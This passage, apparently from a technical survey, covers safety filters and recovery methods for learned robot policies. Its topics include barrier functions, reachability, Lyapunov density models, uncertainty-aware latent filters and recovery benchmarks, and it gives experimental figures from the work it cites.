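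A fallback can also take over completely instead of correcting the policy's actions. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) certify a tube of states around a recovery path. The policy runs unaltered inside the tube, and a recovery controller takes over before the system leaves it. The distance to the recovery path then shrinks exponentially. The guarantee holds for disturbances that push outwards no faster than the recovery controller pulls inwards at the tube's edge.

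Berrueta and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle with a radius between 0.66 and 0.80 m. The fast flight plan assumed a radius of 0.30 m, and the recovery path allowed for the full 0.80 m. Their method and a backup barrier filter both succeeded in all 20 trials, but their method reached the goal in 22.5% less time. Its clearance from the obstacle was 15 cm, compared with 23 cm for the barrier filter.

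The quadrotor crashed in all 20 trials with an ordinary barrier filter. This is weak evidence against barrier functions in general, because the filter kept the quadrotor out of the region the experimenters had specified, the 0.30 m obstacle, but that was the wrong region to specify.

The certified rate of return was slow, at 0.14 per second, which halves the distance about every five seconds. The recovery controller also keeps control once it has taken over, unless a further check shows that the original policy can safely resume. In the rain, the method repeatedly brought a full-size autonomous racing car back from an aggressive racing line at the limits of its grip.

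### Neural barrier functions

A neural network can learn h instead. Bhave and Khound (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*. They simulate a braking manoeuvre from each sampled state and label the state safe if the vehicle avoids the obstacle. They then train the network with penalties for misclassifying labelled states and for violating the barrier condition at sampled states.

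A low penalty does not certify a barrier, because a system can escape through a single gap. Bhave and Khound show how an average can hide such a gap. One of their quadrotor networks received the speed of the drone's rotation but not its direction. Near the edge of its region, the network met the barrier condition at 99.97% of randomly sampled states, but the figure fell to 69.6% when they sampled only states with no rotation. Random sampling almost never produces these states, although a hovering drone is in one much of the time. With coordinates that included the direction, the figure was 99.1%.

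A verifier can cover the states between samples by dividing the state space into small boxes and computing bounds on the network's output and slope that hold throughout each box. If the barrier condition holds for the worst case within these bounds, it holds at every state in the box. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this with pairs of linear bounds and handles much larger networks than earlier tools based on logical solvers.

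The boxes have to be tiny. For a simple point mass, Bhave and Khound could certify 35.1% of randomly chosen boxes with sides of 0.1, and 99.6% with sides of 0.00125. Because they checked a random sample, this is an estimate of how much of the region is sound, not a proof for all of it. For the 12-variable quadrotor, they checked only individual states.

They mainly study transfer to new surroundings. A network that learns the positions of particular obstacles is useless when those obstacles move, so their network takes as input the vehicle's state relative to a single obstacle, and the filter evaluates it once for each obstacle on the map. They proved that a verified barrier remains valid for any arrangement of obstacles, provided that the relative coordinates are enough to predict how they will change, or that the check allows for whatever information is missing. The safety guarantee also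 assumes that one action can satisfy the conditions for all the obstacles at once, and it holds only while the vehicle stays within the verified range.

A network that isn't given the obstacle's direction can cause avoidable crashes. An aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it, while one approaching from above can brake much harder with its engine. Bhave and Khound trained one network without the obstacle's direction. In 65 fast approaches from below where braking could have prevented a crash, the filter using this network crashed 16 times, compared with 5 for a network that had the direction.

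On new maps, the full quadrotor system had no collisions in 576 runs from rest. It did not rely on the network alone, because before each action the controller also simulated the next step and braked if the prediction looked unsafe. Without that check, 5 of the 576 runs ended in a collision. One reason is that the barrier condition applies at every instant, while the controller held each action for 0.05 seconds. (If our drone held its permitted descent of 2 m/s for a whole second, it would go from x = 1 to x = −1.)

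The quadrotor network was also conservative. Braking could avoid a crash from 103 of the fast starts, but the network classified only 48 of those as safe. None of the 48 ended in a crash.

In these results, the obstacles were new but the vehicle's dynamics stayed the same. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes in the dynamics, such as wind or a payload. During the flight, a small network learns the difference between the motion the model predicts and the vehicle's actual motion. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then uses the network's recent errors to estimate how wrong it may be, and the filter enforces the barrier condition for the worst case within that range. If the drone in the downdraught estimated the air's downward speed at 0.9 m/s, give or take 0.2, the filter would require u ≥ −2x + 1.1, and the drone would stay above its minimum altitude.

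Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram quadrotor around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the dynamics changing smoothly. In their simulations, they set the range to contain the true difference with a probability of only 60%. That figure applies to a single prediction, and the controller makes 100 decisions a second, so it is not the probability of a safe flight.

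### Barriers and reachability compared

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What is known about states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Dynamics, failure set, limits on disturbances | The largest safe set | Failure is unavoidable in the worst case |
| Barrier function | Dynamics and a valid h | The system stays in h's region | It returns if the condition has a solution all the way back |
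| Backup barrier function | Dynamics, a fallback controller, a small set to end in | A safe action exists throughout the certified set | The fallback fails or runs out of time; another controller might succeed |
| Neural barrier function | Dynamics, samples, a proof that the condition holds | The same as for a barrier function, where the proof applies | The same as for a barrier function, where the proof applies |

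The barrier condition does not itself require extra caution. Ames and colleagues report a converse theorem for bounded regions with a well-behaved edge: if some controller can keep the system inside, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for some α. The hard part is finding a region where some controller can keep the system. Reachability analysis computes such a region, but a barrier designer has to supply one.

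Engineers can therefore use reachability analysis to improve a barrier filter. In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) start with a small backup set and work backwards to find states from which a controller can steer the system safely into that set within a fixed time. Under certain conditions, these states form a larger backup set, which lets the barrier filter certify more states.

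## Can an agent be kept within its training data?

Reachability analysis and barrier functions both need someone to specify what the agent must avoid. With a learned policy, another reason to avoid a state is that the training data don't cover it. Much of the same mathematics works if states with little training data are treated as obstacles.

A familiar action can still lead to states outside the training data, so Kang and colleagues proposed a score that also accounts for future states, which they call a Lyapunov density model.

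### Lyapunov density models

Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a, and let c be the lowest density the engineer will accept. The quantity −log P(s, a) measures rarity, because it rises as the data get thinner. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G(s, a) that meets two conditions for every state and action:

1. From the state s′ that a leads to, some action a′ satisfies G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a).
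2. G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

The invariance theorem follows from conditions 1 and 2. If the agent's current state and action score at most −log c, condition 1 guarantees that a next action also scoring at most −log c exists, and the same holds at every later step. By condition 2, rarity never exceeds the score, so the density never falls below c if the agent keeps choosing such actions. The states and actions with G ≤ −log c therefore form a control-invariant set, meaning that an agent that starts inside the set can always choose to stay in it.

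Many functions meet both conditions, and some of them forbid far more than necessary. The least restrictive is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of (max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t))

This is the safety value function with its signs reversed. It still evaluates the best plan at its worst moment, but measures how rare the state is in the training data instead of how far it is from failure.

Suppose c = 0.1, so the limit on G is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. Action A has a density of 0.5 but leads only to states where the density is 0.01. Action B keeps the agent at a density of 0.2.

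| Action | Density now | Lowest density later | −log P now | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A density model allows both actions, since 0.5 and 0.2 are both above 0.1, but the Lyapunov density model rules out A because A's value of 4.6 is over the limit.

To compute G, start from G = −log P and repeatedly apply the backup

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of γ G(s′, a′) }

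With γ = 1, the first pass raises A's score from 0.7 to 4.6 and leaves B's at 1.6. Kang and colleagues proved that repeated passes converge to the formula above wherever its value is finite. As in the safety equation, a discount factor γ below 1 can prevent the test from detecting problems many steps away. With γ = 0.9, A would pass the test if the sparse states were seven steps away, because 0.9⁷ × 4.6 is 2.2.

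The size of the resulting set depends heavily on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards unless controlled. If the data come from random actions centred on zero, the most common actions are too weak to stop the spiral, and an agent can stay in dense data only in a tiny region near the centre. If the data come from a stabilising controller with added noise, the set includes most of the dense region.

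A planner that checks the data density at every step of its plan can still fail, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which the planner earns reward by moving right along a line and the data thin out just beyond the horizon. After the first step, the data contain only rightward moves, so by the time the planner detects the sparse data ahead, it can turn back only by making a move that the data don't contain.

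### Testing the constraint

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopper to a target position, landing a spacecraft on a pad and controlling a patient's blood glucose with insulin. The datasets contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million recorded transitions. At each step, a planner sampled between 1,024 and 8,000 random actions and used a learned model of the dynamics to choose the best one that met the constraint.

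Across five training runs per task, the Lyapunov constraint had better median performance on all three tasks than a plain density constraint, a limit on the disagreement between five dynamics models, or no constraint. The threshold for each constraint was tuned for the comparison. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded because it tended to choose actions whose outcomes the learned model wrongly predicted to be good.

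The comparison probably overstates the Lyapunov model's advantage somewhat. The planner looked only one step ahead, which is where a plain density check is weakest. For the hopper and the spacecraft, Kang and colleagues also assigned artificially low densities to the points where recorded runs ended early, such as when the hopper fell over. This gave the Lyapunov model information about failure that the plain density model apparently lacked.

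The invariance theorem assumes an exact G. For a trained network, Kang and colleagues bound the average error by Rε/(1 − γ), plus a term that shrinks with more passes. Here ε is the fitting error in one pass, and R is the largest factor by which an agent can increase its data density from any starting point. If an agent can move from very sparse data to very dense data, R is so large that the bound has little practical use.

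### Latent safety filters

The hopper has 12 state variables, but a camera image has thousands of pixels, and nobody can write a formula for the distance to a spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addressed both problems with a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

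A classifier trained on images labelled as safe or failed supplies the margin function. Reinforcement learning then solves the discounted safety Bellman equation using the world model's predictions instead of trials on the real robot, so training requires no more spills. The result is a latent safety filter, a least-restrictive filter that works on predicted latent states.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one example run, the value function marked failure as unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. In a test on a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles, with a policy deliberately trained on a bad grip, the filter reduced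 the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, with 15 runs per condition.

How well these filters work depends on what the world model's training data covers. An image-based filter trained on 2,000 random drives kept a simulated car safe from 240 of 250 starting states, almost as many as a learned filter that knew the car's exact position (246). When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That gap made the filter too cautious, but other gaps can make it too optimistic.

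### How a doomed state can look safe

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses the word hallucination for a prediction that looks plausible but has no connection with reality. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never enters a forbidden region. The model predicted that a car driving into the region would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A reachability calculation that relies on this prediction treats the forbidden region as an escape route, so it can give a positive value to a state from which the car is bound to fail.

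Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a pattern that may explain such jumps. On four simulated control tasks, they had a common type of world model make predictions from unfamiliar states. The predicted paths tended to drift back towards latent states that the training data covered well, even though the real system had gone elsewhere. The predictions therefore looked more familiar as they became less accurate. They caution that their evidence for the drift itself, from plots of the paths, is qualitative.

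Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar is therefore a poor test. In a version of the car task with no failures in the training data, Seo and colleagues built a filter that used only the density of the predicted latent state, and it classed 44% of the unsafe states as safe. Their own filter, UNISafe, uses the transition that led to the prediction and classed only 5% of the unsafe states as safe.

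### UNISafe: treating ignorance as failure

UNISafe measures unfamiliarity with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Seo and colleagues used five or ten networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Training moves the networks' predictions towards the same answer on familiar transitions, but the predictions can differ elsewhere.

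Disagreement has to be distinguished from ordinary randomness, such as sensor noise, which more data would not remove. UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Identical predictions give u = 0, however wide they are. Suppose two networks predict values 4 units apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1, u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equally wide predictions. If each has a standard deviation of 4, the predictions mostly overlap and u is only 0.12.

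A transition counts as unfamiliar if u exceeds a threshold ε. The margin function then becomes

g(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where z is the latent state, ℓ is the classifier's margin and κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the ensemble disagrees too much. UNISafe solves the safety Bellman equation with this margin, so the filter intervenes before the agent reaches a state from which it can't avoid both failure and unfamiliar transitions. An alarm based on u alone would have the same weakness as the plain density check, because it could go off when no familiar action was left.

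Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome. In the altered version, the blocks had different sizes, weights and friction.

| Blocks | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Usual | Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
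| Usual | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Altered | None | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Altered | Latent safety filter | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Altered | UNISafe | 64% | 22% | 14% |

With the altered blocks, the ordinary latent safety filter barely reduced failures, while UNISafe more than halved them. UNISafe also intervened much more often. With the usual blocks, it replaced 37.7% of the policy's actions, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary filter.

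Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm replay the actions from 50 Jenga runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter but in only 8% with UNISafe. The replayed actions do not adjust after the filter intervenes, so this test measures whether the filter prevents a collapse, not whether the robot can finish its turn.

If even the fallback action would lead to too much disagreement, UNISafe can stop the robot and wait for a human. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour but halted when the camera image was very different from the training images.

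### What the calibration guarantees

The filter would stop the robot constantly if its threshold were too low and miss real hazards if it were too high. In the car task with no recorded failures, the filter detected 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using runs held out from training. For each of the 100 held-out runs in the block task, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of the run's transitions stayed below. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the threshold. If a new run comes from the same source as the held-out runs, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its transitions will fall below the threshold. For Jenga, they used 30 held-out runs and set both percentages to 90%.

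This calibration guarantees few false alarms on familiar transitions, but not that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain none. An ensemble that produced random numbers could be calibrated the same way and would miss about 95% of unfamiliar transitions. Detection depends on whether the networks disagree more outside their training data.

Disagreement between networks can fail to reveal a change in dynamics. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on ordinary driving and then added a slippery patch where the simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast. The images still looked familiar and the networks had all learned the old dynamics, so they made the same wrong prediction. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

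Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state that the encoder computes from the next camera image. Their filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction and acts on the lowest safety value within that radius. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. They also replayed failed throws on a real robot arm that was supposed to tip a tomato into a bin. With delayed camera images, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the older filters, which included UNISafe. However, the method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, and Cao and Bansal give no formal guarantee of safety.

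Calibrating on dangerous actions gives a different guarantee. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets thresholds so that a filter has at most a 2% probability of accepting a new hazard, provided the hazard resembles those used for calibration. This requires labelled examples of hazards. The filter also refuses some safe actions, and how many depends on what the latent state contains.

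The test compared three filters in a maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that only the camera could detect. One filter used the world model's ordinary latent state, one used a world model that also learned from the safety labels, and one used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. All three accepted about 2% of hazards overall.

| Latent state used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
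|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had discarded information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene but not in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent state never distinguished the two scenes. An overall miss rate of 2% can therefore hide a much higher rate for one kind of hazard. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of runs and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, these collision rates fell to 6% and 1%.

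### The cost of staying with familiar data

The hopper shows the trade-off most clearly. When Kang and colleagues set a low density threshold, the planner relied on bad predictions and the hopper fell over. At a medium threshold, it hopped to its target. At a high threshold, it stayed within its training data by standing still, so it did not accomplish the task.

Filters based on disagreement can also stall a robot. When Seo and colleagues applied UNISafe to a second policy for the block task, failures fell from 44% to 15%, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%. Cao and Bansal saw the same trade-off on a simulated arm. When they disturbed the world model's inputs or timing, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared, but it often left the arm stuck in states that the filter classified as unfamiliar.

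A new task can be impossible under such a constraint even when it is physically safe. An agent confined to cells 3 to 6 of the corridor will never slide into the pit, but it also can't run an errand in cell 9, even if it has a key to the door. A constraint based on density or disagreement cannot distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. The Jenga filter, for example, can detect that a tower has an entirely different arrangement of blocks, but it cannot reliably protect that tower.

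*AnySafe* (2025) describes a latent safety filter that takes an image of the situation to avoid as an input, so a user can choose a new hazard without retraining, even while the robot is running. The filter's predictions still come from the same world model, so their accuracy is limited by that model's training data.

Engineers usually need to collect more data to expand what an agent can safely do. Seo and colleagues measured the effect in the car task by adding random drives to an initial set of 1,000 careful ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

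| Random drives added | 0 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| UNISafe | 84% | 93% | 97% |

With a dataset of 500 random drives, treating unfamiliarity as failure no longer affected accuracy. But 6.7% of the states in that dataset were failures, and collecting those outside simulation would require crashing a real car.

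## Can a robot policy find its way back after it has been thrown off course?

Safety filters and density constraints are meant to keep a robot inside its safe or familiar region. A shove or a failed grasp can still put it outside, and it then needs a recovery policy. The main designs differ in what triggers recovery and which states the robot tries to reach.

### Climbing back to familiar states

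Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, used the training data as the target for recovery. They estimated how densely human demonstrations covered the space around a robot's gripper, and their recovery policy moved the gripper in the direction where this density rose fastest.

The robot observed the scene through a camera, and a change in pixel values is not a command that an arm can carry out. Reichlin and colleagues therefore trained an encoder E, which turns each image into a point in three-dimensional space. They trained it so that a gripper movement a shifts the point by a:

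E(image after the movement) = E(image before it) + a

The arm can then move in the direction of rising density at that point. The encoder needed only six recordings of the arm moving about, 1,741 steps in all, and it worked for a second task without retraining.

This design has no moment of handover. At every step the robot executes a weighted average:

action = w × (task policy's action) + (1 − w) × (recovery action)

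The weight w is higher where the demonstrations are dense and lower where they are sparse.

In the main test, a real robot arm had to pick up a small container and drop it into a larger one. A policy cloned from 120 demonstrations completed the task in 25% of 20 trials, and in 55% with recovery added. When the experimenters first moved the gripper in a random direction, recovery raised the completion rate from 10% to 70%. On the second task, pushing the container across the table, recovery made little difference (25% against 20%).

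The recovery movement is proportional to the slope of the density, and far from the data the density is almost flat. On a bell curve, the slope is about 30,000 times smaller at five standard deviations from the centre than at one, so a gripper pushed that far would barely move back. The slope of the density's logarithm would work better, because on a bell curve it grows with distance from the centre.

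In the corridor, such a policy would step right from cell 2 and save the agent. From cell 8 it would push against the one-way door forever, because the density doesn't show which moves are possible. Unlike a Lyapunov density model, it also doesn't account for anything after the next step.

In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) had a simulated car search for familiar views during an emergency. They measured unfamiliarity by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, less accurately if the image is unfamiliar. The system extrapolates recent errors a few steps ahead and takes over if the forecast exceeds a limit. It then tries actions one after another and learns which ones slow the rise in error.

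Maguire and colleagues chose the rate of increase because the error sometimes has to rise, as when a car brakes in front of a strange object but keeps getting closer until it stops. Their car avoided objects it had not seen in training, and its response took less than two seconds and about 30 data points. The method relies on danger looking unfamiliar, so it would have had little to react to on Cao and Bansal's slippery patch, where the images looked normal.

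Another approach steers a policy while it is generating an action. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) adopts Latent Policy Barrier, which treats the demonstrations' latent states as a boundary. When the current latent state falls outside that boundary, a learned dynamics model steers the next action back towards the demonstrated states.

### Handing over when failure is likely

*Recovery RL* (2020) aims for safety instead of familiarity. It trains a task policy that pursues only the task's reward, and a recovery policy that guides the robot to safety when it is likely to violate a constraint, for example by hitting an obstacle. Before the task policy starts learning, the method uses existing data to learn where violations occur.

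A risk estimate of this kind can be learned like a value function. A violation counts as 1, and the risk of any other state is γ times the expected risk one step later. With γ = 0.9 and a handover threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over up to 11 steps before a certain violation, because 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31, just above the threshold. If the chance of a violation is only one half, the recovery policy takes over at most 4 steps ahead. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to give the recovery policy time to prevent the violation.

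The usual alternative is to train one policy to both pursue reward and avoid violations. *Recovery RL* reports that its method traded off successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than five methods of that type in six simulated settings, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

Reichlin and colleagues object that such methods need either a known constraint or data from unsafe states, both of which can be hard to get for a real robot. Maguire and colleagues add that a recovery policy trained on particular dangers may not work for new dangers.

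### Retracing steps and asking for help

Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, built a recovery policy for a four-legged robot that navigates by camera, without examples of failure or recovery. They retrained the robot's navigation policy so that its latent states for familiar images stay close to a standard bell curve. The alarm score measures how far the current latent state departs from that curve, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for the alarm.

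A technique called Grad-CAM then identifies the parts of the image that raised the score. If the unfamiliar part is on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and asks for human help.

For each failure, the table gives the share of 20 trials that the robot handled correctly. The last column is for a version that chose its recovery actions at random.

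| Failure | Correct response | With Grad-CAM | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera blacked out | Ask for help | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 95% | 75% |
| Stuck among obstacles | Find a way out | 75% | 55% |
| Obstacle suddenly close | Back away, then resume | 85% | 55% |

Only the last two rows measure recovery, since giving up counts as success in the first two. Both versions detected the sudden obstacle in 18 of 20 trials. The robot then recovered in 17 of those trials with Grad-CAM and in 11 with random actions, so knowing where the problem is helps. When the robot was stuck, however, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the wrong area and steered it back into the place where it was stuck.

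With this system, the robot completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered plaza and a park without human intervention. It recovered from trouble at least three times on the way.

Backtracking works here because a walking robot can usually undo its steps. In the corridor, an agent that has just gone from cell 7 to cell 8 can't. *Rewind-IL* (2026) monitors whether a policy's successive plans agree, and if they diverge too far, it returns the robot to a checkpoint from the demonstrations, such as the moment after a completed grasp. This method has a similar limit with robots that handle objects, because moving an arm back to where it was does not put a dropped object back in its gripper.

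### Learning corrections from failures

A robot can also learn what to do after a failure by training on the states that follow it. Recent work does this with vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a policy 100 times on a task and measured its errors at each stage, such as how far the gripper was from an object when it closed. They fitted probability distributions to these errors and sampled new errors from them. They then simulated the physical consequences of the new errors and used a motion planner to generate demonstrations of how to correct them. Each demonstration ended as soon as the immediate problem was solved, for example when the gripper had a firm hold.

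A monitor builds a three-dimensional picture of the gripper and the objects at critical moments, such as when the gripper closes or lets go. If something is out of place, the monitor replaces the policy's instruction with a corrective one, such as "grasp again". The same network carries out both the original and corrective instructions, and the original plan resumes once the stage is complete.

The method raised the average success rate of π0, a widely used policy, from 39.6% to 60.7% on seven simulated two-armed tasks. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, it raised the success rate from 30.8% to 50.0%, while FailSafe, an earlier recovery method, reached 36.3%.

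Xiao and colleagues also tested the parts separately on five simulated tasks:

| Version of π0 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% |
| With the monitor and its instructions | 35.8% |
| With corrective demonstrations | 40.8% |
| With both | 54.8% |

The combined gain of 23 points is much larger than the separate gains of 4 and 9. An instruction to grasp again helps little unless the policy has learned how, and even then the policy needs to be told when to do it. The choice of practice errors also mattered. On a slightly different set of five tasks, the policy succeeded 56.6% of the time when these errors were drawn from the observed mistakes, and 44.4% when they were drawn evenly from the same range.

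The FSR-Bench benchmark starts robots in 36 kinds of failed state. All the policies compared had trained on the same corrections, so the comparison measures the effect of the monitor and its instructions. With them, π0's recovery rate rose from 38.8% to 57.2% for failures that usually need one correction, such as a missed grasp. Just over half of that gain came from a single task, lifting a pot. For failures that need several steps, such as a tipped object or a blocked target, the rate rose only from 15.8% to 21.2%.

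Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, left the original policy unchanged and added a correction to its output:

action = policy's action + β × correction

Here β is 1 during recovery and 0 otherwise. A separate vision-language model uses five camera images taken 15 seconds apart to identify the type of failure, such as a can dropped on the ground. If the type is in a catalogue and the model's confidence is high enough, the system switches on a correction trained for that failure in simulation.

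The corrections come from reinforcement learning, and their quality depended heavily on the reward. Hu and colleagues rewarded each kind of progress only when it made sense, so that moving towards the bin, for example, earned nothing until the gripper held the can. Average success on three simulated tasks was 36.7% without recovery, 48.3% with rewards chosen for each failure but not restricted in this way, and 66.7% with the full method. On a physical robot, successes in 60 trials rose from 16 to 37.

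The vision-language model identified the right failure in about 85% of cases on the physical robot, but it only had to choose among the known failures of the current task. A failure missing from the catalogue triggers no correction. The images also span a minute, which is too slow to respond to a can that is slipping, though it is fine for one already on the floor.

*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) also leaves the policy unchanged. It works with policies that predict a future scene before they act. After a failure, it gives the policy a more suitable scene to aim for.

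Some robots need no separate recovery policy because their training starts from a bad state. In *PDM* (2026), a legged robot trained only to get up from lying face down also recovered from pushes. It regained its balance in a few steps after a mild push, and it fell and got up again after a hard one.

### Starting many policies from the same failure

These success rates are hard to compare because each experiment used its own robots and failures. Li and colleagues built RoboRecover, a benchmark that starts different policies from the same failed states. It has 1,000 scenarios on each of two simulation platforms, including 200 per platform set aside for testing.

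Each scenario stores the actions that led to the failure. The simulator rebuilds the state by restarting the task and replaying those actions. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if the replay left the robot's hand and the objects within 2 mm of their original positions. The policy under test then takes over, with no memory of the replay and a full allowance of steps. It succeeds if it finishes the original task, whether or not it returns to familiar states.

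| Policy on LIBERO | Success from normal starts | Success from recovery points |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

π0.5 leads UnifoLM by 16.4 percentage points at the recovery points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 23.8), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

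A policy's recovery rate also varied with the stage of the task. On RoboTwin, the other platform, a policy called LingBot-VA recovered in 86% of cases when the arm was badly positioned on its way to an object, but in only 22% when this happened while placing one. Fast-WAM recovered in 65% of the placing cases.

### What the recovery rates mean

Li and colleagues ran four reference policies five times each from every candidate state and kept the state only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. Removing the very easy and nearly hopeless states makes policies easier to tell apart, but the benchmark then doesn't show how common such states are. UnifoLM's rate of 48% therefore doesn't mean that it recovers from about half of its mistakes.

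Suppose policies always recover from 60 of every 100 deviations, never recover from 20, and recover half the time from the other 20. Their true recovery rate is 70%, but the benchmark score would be 50% because the filter keeps only the last group. If policies instead always recovered from 20 and never from 60, the true rate would be 30%, but the score would still be 50%.

The filter may also explain why some policies did almost as well from recovery points as from normal starts. On RoboTwin, π0.5 completed 34.5% of tasks from normal starts and 32.6% from recovery points. The normal starts had not gone through the same filter, so some may have been harder for π0.5 than the recovery points.

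Most of the 200 LIBERO test scenarios were also created deliberately. Li and colleagues produced 127 by adding random errors to a policy's movements, and human operators created another 31. Only 42 came from ordinary mistakes in undisturbed runs, and 5 of those were UnifoLM's.

UnifoLM's results from normal starts suggest that it recovers much more often in ordinary use. It failed in only 1.17% of those runs. If it went astray in 5% of them, it must have recovered from about three-quarters of its deviations. (Nobody has measured the 5%, so this is only an illustration.)

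On RoboTwin, policies score 15 to 20% from their own failed states, while the best alternative scores 58 to 70%. Selection also inflates this gap, because annotators discarded any deviation that the original policy later corrected. If two equally good policies could each recover from a different random half of all states, testing them only on states where the first one failed would make the first look useless and the second look much better.

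The figures of 58 to 70% also come from choosing the best of five policies after seeing the results. The other policies' rates ranged from 32 to 70%. Even the lowest was well above the original policies' rates.

Other policies recovered from many of these states, so the original policies' failures there were not inevitable. We can't work out what share of all robot failures is recoverable, because the filter discarded states where fewer than 2 of the 20 attempts succeeded, and Li and colleagues had already excluded irreversible damage.

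A second benchmark shows how much results depend on which failures are tested. For *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 failed states from undisturbed runs of LIBERO tasks and describe no filter by difficulty. The OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded in 94.5 to 98.4% of normal runs, depending on the group of tasks, but in only 15.6 to 32.6% of runs from the failed states. It succeeded in 39 to 57% of cases when it only had to repeat a failed action, but in at most 9% when it first had to clear up something else it had disturbed, such as an object now in the way.

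This collection also leaves out deviations that policies corrected on their own, so these are not natural recovery rates either. A vision-language model also sorted the failures by difficulty, so some states may be impossible to recover from.

Liu and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT on data that included human demonstrations of recovery. Its recovery rates rose by only 0.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that demonstrations work much better with a monitor. Policies also recovered less often when they carried out longer sequences of actions before taking in a new camera image.

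### Going back or correcting on the spot

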